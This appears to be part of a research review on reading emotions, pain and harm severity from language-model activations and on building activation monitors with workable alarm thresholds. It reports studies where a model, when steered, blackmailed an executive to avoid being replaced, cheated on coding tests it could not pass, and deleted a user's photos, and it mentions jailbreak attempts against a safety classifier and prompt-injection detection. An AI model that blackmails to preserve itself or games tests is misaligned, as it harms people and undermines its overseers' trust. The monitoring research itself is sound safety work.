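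The tests of harmful behaviour did vary the steering strength. In one, an earlier version of the model read company emails and learned that it would be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation length raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. On coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to 70% as the steering strength of the "desperate" vector went from −10% to +10%.

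These rates are graded, but the underlying state may be all-or-nothing. Each run either ends in blackmail or doesn't, so the rate would also rise if such a state occurred in more runs. The transcripts provide some evidence that the state itself gets stronger. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered against "calm", visible signs of agitation, such as outbursts in capitals, increased with steering strength.

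The "angry" vector shows why a single behaviour is a poor measure of intensity. Blackmail peaked at a strength of 2.5% and then declined, but the decline doesn't mean that the anger weakened. At 10%, the model was so angry in tone that it exposed the affair to the whole company, and so lost its leverage for blackmail.

It is also unclear how steering strengths relate to natural readings. The researchers report strengths as a share of activation length, but often report readings as z-scores or on a scale set separately for each transcript. With a separate scale for each transcript, the highest reading in one can represent a smaller projection than a middling reading in another. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, higher "desperate" readings went with more blackmail, but the prompts also differed in content. Researchers could test the relationship directly by checking whether a natural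 rise in the reading and an equal artificial one change behaviour by the same amount.

### Stories with graded intensity

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides texts that could help test whether projections grow with emotional intensity. The set has 192 short stories that evoke one of eight emotions at peak intensity without naming it, and 192 neutral versions with the same characters and setting. In one story, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, he discovers that the fund has grown by 4%. Another 48 stories evoke the same emotions at moderate intensity, and 48 more are vivid but unemotional.

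Keeman predicts that a model's activations should change with intensity if they measure emotion, but stay about the same within each emotion if they only categorise it. Keeman didn't test this on activations, and nobody seems to have done so since. An ordinary text classifier gave the peak stories an average probability of 0.439 of being emotional, the moderate stories 0.287 and the neutral ones 0.236.

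That result shows how easily certainty can look like intensity. The classifier was trained on emotion categories and outputs a probability, yet that probability follows the order expected of an intensity scale. The stories also mix the two. Keeman made the moderate ones milder by making events less severe, more distant in time or ambiguous, and ambiguity lowers certainty as well as intensity. A probe that passed this test might still measure only how clear the emotion is. One psychologist wrote and graded all the stories, so having other people rate both clarity and intensity would make the set more useful.

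*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) also used graded wording, adding slight, moderate or extreme emotion to medical questions. Accuracy changed little, with no consistent trend across three models. This result isn't evidence about projections, because a model's activations could vary with the intensity of the emotion without changing its medical answers.

### A direction for pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their definition of pain includes physical pain, grief, humiliation, acting against one's values and repeated failure. Half of their 200 main sentences describe pain. The other half are controls that describe fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless sensations or neutral facts. Every sentence ends in "I feel:". The direction is the difference between the average activations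 for the two halves, after removing the main directions of variation among the controls.

Barenholtz ran the same analysis on static word embeddings. The table shows AUROC on sentences not used to build the direction, for the main set and for a second set written to a strict template.

| Source of the score | Natural sentences | Template sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword baseline | 0.73 | 0.67 |
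| Static word embeddings | 0.85–0.88 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 |

Word associations therefore account for much, but not all, of the separation. Static embeddings also separated pain from intense positive experiences poorly, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71, while every language model separated the two. All of these figures measure detection, and none of the sentences is rated for how much pain it describes.

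Other results from the same study are evidence against reading the projection as an amount of pain. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote sentences about injuries in which the person explicitly feels nothing. These sentences scored between −0.4 and +0.3, on a scale where pain sentences averaged about +0.7 to +0.9 and controls about −0.7. A monitor that treated the projection as a pain scale would report moderate pain for people described as feeling none. The direction partly responds to injury, and the model may not have fully processed the negation by the last token.

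The projection also depends on whose pain it is. Across 420 short conversations, those with harm directed at the model, such as insults or gaslighting, had an average z-score of +0.43, compared with −0.35 for neutral conversations and −0.60 for those about a user's suffering. Conversations with users in physical pain, including some with broken arms or kidney stones, scored −1.43, lower than casual chat, so the direction doesn't measure how severe the pain in a conversation is.

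Tagliabue and colleagues interpret this as a response to harm that concerns the model itself. Word associations don't explain the gap well, since it was 1.03 in the language models but between −0.44 and 0.30 in static embeddings. When the user aimed the same insults at themselves instead of at the model, the reading rose about half as much above its level in neutral conversations. But because the activations come from just before the reply, the direction might represent the pain of whoever speaks next rather than the model's own. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) found the same pattern in some early and middle layers, but results from late layers contradicted it.

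What a direction measures also depends on the sentences it is contrasted with. Tagliabue and colleagues' pain direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with their fear direction, but they built it by subtracting fear sentences. When they built both directions against neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose to 0.58. A higher reading on this second pain direction could mean more distress in general rather than more pain.

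### Steering towards pain

As Tagliabue and colleagues steered models more strongly along the pain direction, the models' text first expressed vague discomfort, then worthlessness and failure, and finally became repetitive or nonsensical. The order was the same in all 25 models, which makes the direction look like an intensity scale. However, some models broke down at a third of the strength that others tolerated.

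Ferrara's counts also rise with steering strength. With no steering, none of ten completions contained words such as "ashamed" or "worthless". With steering at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 times the typical activation length, 3, 9 and 10 out of ten did. But these counts measure how many completions contain such words, not how severe the distress is. At the two higher strengths, more than half of the matching completions included the words only in lists of options, such as "a) Guilty b) Happy". None of Ferrara's 160 completions mentioned physical pain.

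Tagliabue and colleagues also fine-tuned models to stop denying that they have feelings, then had them choose between two buttons. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 32B chose to delete the user's photos without steering and when steered with each of four directions of equal length.

| Alternative to deleting the photos | None | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
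| Turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

The direction clearly affects behaviour, and the comparison with the lamp distinguishes it from sadness. But the effect doesn't increase smoothly with steering strength. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model. At 1.5 times the strength, choices depended on which button came first. Tagliabue and colleagues speculate that the signal has little effect until it passes a threshold.

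The steered model also didn't behave as if it were trying to end the state. When offered a button that would relieve its pain with no downside, the model pressed it 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. When asked which of two buttons was better and which was worse, it gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts the model's avoidance of harm rather than making it seek relief, though they note that some animals also stop trying to escape pain they can't control.

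### Do models report injected pain?

Ferrara tested whether models can report this state. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B answered neutral questions while Ferrara added the pain direction at strengths from 0.3 to 1.5 times the typical activation length. In a new turn, Ferrara asked what had changed, offering pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing as answers. Steering can alter the first answer in ways that reveal the emotion, so as a control, Ferrara also showed the model the same text without steering.

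The models almost never named the pain. The two smaller models did so in one of 36 combinations of model version, question wording and strength. In that case Llama was right in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B named it in none of 2,880 steered trials. Leaving the direction on during the question made little difference. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models then named the pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

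The information was still in the activations. A linear probe at the point where the report begins distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. After training on 80 tasks, the two smaller models learned to report the injected state correctly on all 40 held-out tasks. The failure to report pain therefore doesn't show that the state is absent or has no effect.

The probe combined all the injected strengths and predicted only which state was present, so its accuracy doesn't show that strength can be read from the activations. The models' reports included an intensity rating, but the models nearly always reported "nothing", so the ratings provide little information about strength. Training a regression probe to predict the injected strength would test whether the activations retain it, and training the model to report that strength would test whether the model can use that information.

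### Representation, function and feeling

Separating pain from fear in a model's activations is evidence about what the model represents, and changing its choice of buttons by steering is evidence about how those representations function. Neither result shows that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" for effects on behaviour and say that these don't imply subjective experience. Tagliabue and colleagues likewise say they haven't shown that a model consciously experiences the pain direction.

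Self-reports don't settle the question either. Developers often train models to deny having feelings, and Ferrara's trained models learned from examples to give the right label, which a model could do whether or not it experiences anything. Removing the trained denial from Qwen didn't make it name the pain.

The distinction between representing pain and feeling it also applies to amounts. A model may need to represent severe pain to predict what a character in agony says next, just as a novelist can imagine agony without being in it. A projection that perfectly matched human ratings of pain would measure the severity of the represented pain, so doubling it would not show that anyone was suffering twice as much.

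## What follows for monitoring a model?

A monitor reads a model's activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Most monitors are probes trained on yes-or-no labels, such as harmful or harmless. A graded monitor would instead predict an amount, such as the severity of the harm.

### What a graded reading adds

A graded reading lets reviewers start with the worst cases. If a yes-or-no alarm flags 600 conversations a day and reviewers have time for 50, they can't tell from the alarm alone which to read. The score behind the alarm can help, because it ranks cases by the strength of the evidence. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), a hospital system scores how unusual a decision about a patient's care is. The share of alerts that were true rose from 25% among the lowest scores to 66% among the highest.

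A well-calibrated binary probe ranks requests by how likely they are to be harmful, not by how much harm they would do. Suppose one request has a 90% chance of being a petty scam that would do one unit of harm, and another has a 20% chance of being part of an attack that would do 50 units. The expected harm is 0.9 for the first request and 10 for the second, but the probe would rank the first higher.

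A graded reading can also show a trend. If the average severity of requests rises from 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale, the average reading will rise too, though an alarm set at 8 may hardly ever go off. A single score can also trigger different responses at different thresholds. A company might log a conversation at 3, send it to a reviewer at 5 and stop it at 8.

A binary probe is enough when every case above a threshold gets the same response, people agree on the threshold, and it is unlikely to change. It is also enough for deciding which cases need a closer look. Yes-or-no labels are usually easier to collect than graded ones, and a probe trained at the right threshold doesn't have to predict differences that nobody will act on.

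### Why regression predictions shrink towards the mean

Suppose severity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a case at severity 2 is worse than about 98% of cases. A regression probe predicts the average severity, ŷ, of cases with similar activations, and the true severity is y = ŷ + e. The error e is uncorrelated with ŷ, because any correlation could have been used to improve the predictions. The covariance of ŷ and y therefore equals the variance of ŷ, which is R² because y has a variance of 1.

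Now take all the cases with the same true severity and average their predictions. If severities and errors follow normal distributions, the average is

average ŷ = (covariance of ŷ and y / variance of y) × y = R² × y

With an R² of 0.6, cases at severity 2 get an average prediction of 1.2. Individual predictions have a variance of R²(1 − R²) = 0.24 around this average, or a standard deviation of 0.49. An alarm threshold of 2 is 0.8 above the average, or 1.63 standard deviations, so only about 5% of these cases set off the alarm. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases, of which 228 have a severity of 2 or more.

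| Alarm set at | Share of cases at severity 2 that set it off | All cases flagged | Flagged cases with a severity of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 49 | 32 |
| 1.2 | 50% | 607 | 150 |

Lowering the alarm threshold to 1.2 catches half of the cases at severity 2, but it flags about 6% of all cases, and three-quarters of the flagged cases are below severity 2. Even with an R² of 0.9, a threshold of 2 would catch only a quarter of the cases at severity 2.

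Cases with a prediction of 1.2 have an average severity of 1.2, so the probe isn't biased in the usual sense. Moderate cases far outnumber severe ones, so most fairly high readings come from moderate cases. Dividing every prediction by 0.6 would raise the average reading for cases at severity 2 from 1.2 to 2, but an alarm at 2 on the new scale would flag the same cases as an alarm at 1.2 on the old one. Only a more accurate probe would catch a larger share of the severe cases without flagging more of the others.

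The right threshold for flagging a case depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. When the prediction is 1.2, the true severity has a standard deviation of 0.63 around it, so there is about a 10% chance that the case is severe (2 or more). When the prediction is 2, the chance is 50%. Flagging a case makes sense if the chance that it is severe, times the harm of a miss, is greater than the chance that it isn't, times the harm of a false alarm. The threshold should therefore be 1.2 if a miss is about nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 2 if they are equally bad.

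Shrinkage also makes trends look smaller. If every case became 0.5 more severe, the average reading would rise by 0.3, assuming readings still depend on severity in the same way. With 100 cases a day, the daily average varies by about 0.08 by chance, so the rise would be visible within a day or two. Alarms set at a reading of 2 would increase only from 0.5 to 1.4 a day, which would take much longer to notice.

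One can check for shrinkage by averaging the readings at each true level in a new labelled sample and counting how many cases at each level set off the alarm. R² alone doesn't show these averages or counts.

### From a good ranking to a working alarm

A monitor can rank cases well and still miss many of them at a tolerable rate of false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor for high-stakes messages that combined an activation probe with features of the text. Its AUROC was 0.957, but it caught only 64% of high-stakes messages when the threshold was meant to allow false alarms on at most 5% of low-stakes ones. The threshold, set cautiously from 69 low-stakes messages, was stricter than intended and produced false alarms on only 0.7% of new low-stakes messages.

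Training a probe for the highest AUROC isn't always best for an alarm. To predict whether a model would refuse a request, Gao trained one probe to do well at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection worse, so this method isn't reliable.

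The number of harmless examples limits how strict a threshold one can justify. Suppose we set the alarm at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases. If the true false-alarm rate at that score were above 5%, the chance that none of the *m* cases scored higher would be less than 0.95ᵐ. To make this chance less than 5%, we need

m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

so at least 59 harmless cases. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1% needs almost 3,000. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 independent harmless cases were available, too few for even a 10% limit, so the monitor had no valid threshold.

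False alarms also add up when a monitor checks the same conversation repeatedly. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks have a 40% chance of at least one. Setting the threshold using the highest reading in each harmless conversation makes the limit on false alarms apply to whole conversations.

### Unfamiliar values, curves and new domains

A severity probe trained on mild and moderate cases may give meaningless readings for catastrophic ones, much as the place probes failed on continents left out of training. One can check this by leaving the most severe level out of training and seeing whether its cases still read higher than all the others. If they don't, the monitor shouldn't be trusted above the levels it was trained on.

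The training range also matters for properties other than severity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for detecting misuse generalised badly from short inputs to long ones. Reporting results separately for each range of input lengths is a useful check.

When a model encodes a quantity along a curve, a linear probe can mistake an extreme case for a moderate one. On the three-quarter arc, the probe gives the highest value the same prediction as a value of 1. More data won't fix this if the probe still reads a single straight direction. A plot of the average reading at each true level would reveal a drop at the top of the scale. One remedy is a separate binary probe for the most severe level. A straight line can separate one end of the arc from the rest, so a logistic probe could identify the extreme cases that the regression probe misreads.

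In a new domain, a probe can keep ranking inputs as well as before while the same score comes to mean something different, as happened with confidence probes on mathematics problems. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, found the same problem with false alarms. They set their probe's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The same thresholds flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in a similar test set, 5.73% of harmless questions about cybersecurity and only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions.

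Gao's thresholds erred in the worse direction, giving more false alarms than intended. One monitor predicted whether an AI agent would follow a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. A threshold meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% with the activation probe and 20% with the combined monitor. Gao calculated that a result this far off would be very unlikely if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold.

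Checking a probe in a new domain means labelling a sample from that domain, comparing the probe's average reading with the true value at each level, and counting the false alarms. If only the scale has changed, refitting it on this sample is enough. If the ranking has also got worse, the probe needs new training data.

### Probes in production

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to obtain information about weapons of mass destruction. Its probe computes a weighted sum of activations from all the layers. The labels record whether a whole exchange between user and model is harmful. The main probe learned from a larger classifier's estimates of the probability that an exchange is harmful. These estimates can take any value from 0 to 1, but they don't measure how severe the harm is. Training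 on yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

The probe produces a score at every token, so one stray high score could block a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores, which are log-odds, over 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −3.25, and the text still counts as harmless. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through.

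Smoothing a graded monitor's readings would also make a short severe passage look mild. Four tokens at severity 8 and twelve at 0 average 2. A monitor with smoothing would need testing on short passages of known severity.

Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate language model with 4 billion parameters. In the full system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the log-odds from the probe and the classifier.

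In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the 0.05% isn't a false-alarm rate, and the trial didn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed. The evidence about misses comes from paid testers, who made about 198,000 attempts to get around the system and found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

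OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for monitoring the company's own use of its models. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and people. A binary probe suits the first layer because it only has to include harmful cases among the cases it passes on.

Alfano and colleagues' probe can do more without a second stage. They trained it on more than a million passages from AI agents' sessions, each labelled harmful or harmless. At the 5% setting, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. Kimi K3 rated each passage's harmfulness from 0 to 100, but Alfano and colleagues checked these ratings only against yes-or-no labels. Coarse ratings like these also make it harder to set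 a threshold, because when many passages share a whole-number score, moving the threshold by one point can take the false-alarm rate from below the limit to above it.

### Harm monitors against the model's own refusals

A monitor adds little if it detects only the requests that the model would refuse anyway. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared 38 ways of reading harm from activations with the refusals of 15 open models. The comparison used 2,248 requests with misleading wording, such as harmful requests with a persuasive justification and harmless ones with violent-sounding words.

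Any monitor can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each threshold so that the monitor flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. The table shows the median results across the 15 models. Latent Guard is an existing monitor that compares an activation with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests.

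| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | 32% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |
| Text classifier without access to activations | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |

Reading the activation just before the reply caught the most, but that reading largely tracks whether the model will refuse. Mishra and colleagues showed this with requests that one model refused and another answered. A score that depends only on the request can't track both models' responses, because they are opposite. Scores read at the end of the request hardly tracked whether each model refused, but scores read just before the reply clearly did. Every readout that clearly outperformed the refusals was also closely tied to them.

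At this point, Latent Guard therefore measures how inclined the model is to refuse, which is a graded quantity. It can detect near-refusals that a yes-or-no record of refusals leaves out. Some of its advantage also comes from how Mishra and colleagues identified refusals, by searching replies for standard phrases. In a check of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words.

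This kind of monitor is a poor safeguard against harmful requests that the model is fully willing to answer. It could also mislead someone who used it to grade severity, since the reading might rise only because the model is more likely to refuse. One way to check is to compare mild and severe requests that the model refuses equally often. If their readings are the same, the monitor isn't measuring severity.

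In the same study, when Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless requests with alarming words, a linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests that were worded like attempts to get around safeguards. The models refused only 4% of these. They recommend setting thresholds on difficult harmless examples. These examples should cover every kind of difficulty that will arise in use.

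### No monitor trained on graded severity

Cunningham and colleagues' probes and those tested by Mishra and colleagues were trained on binary labels, harmful or harmless. Other recent monitors also use binary labels, including the one in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which estimates the probability that an agent's actions are unsafe. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) acknowledges that its probes predict binary labels and that real deployments may need finer-grained risk scores. No published activation monitor appears to have been trained on graded severity of harm. The closest are Haldar and colleagues' ordinal probes, which were trained on experts' ratings of summaries rather than harm.

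Graded labels for harm already exist in *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text. It uses GPT-4o to score the severity of requests from 0 to 10. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm; 4 to 6 mean irreversible but non-lethal harm; and 7 to 10 mean lethal or catastrophic harm. The score depends on the consequences of what the user wants, regardless of how well it is hidden. Such labels could help separate severity from certainty, because a well-hidden request for something lethal still gets a high score. But a probe trained on them would also learn any mistakes in GPT-4o's scores.

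*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) has a language model grade the harm in medical advice from 0 to 5, with examples to fix the scale. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5, and suggesting a saline rinse is a 1. A reply with several kinds of harm gets the highest of their grades rather than the sum, because the grades rank harms but aren't amounts that can be added.

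*AI Harmonics* (2025) argues that people may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than inconvenience, but disagree about whether the two steps are equal. An ordinal probe therefore suits such labels better than a ridge probe. It also gives the probability of reaching each level, so a company could set a separate alarm for each one. For example, the company might send a case to a reviewer if the chance of financial loss or worse reaches 30%, or if the chance of bodily harm reaches 2%.
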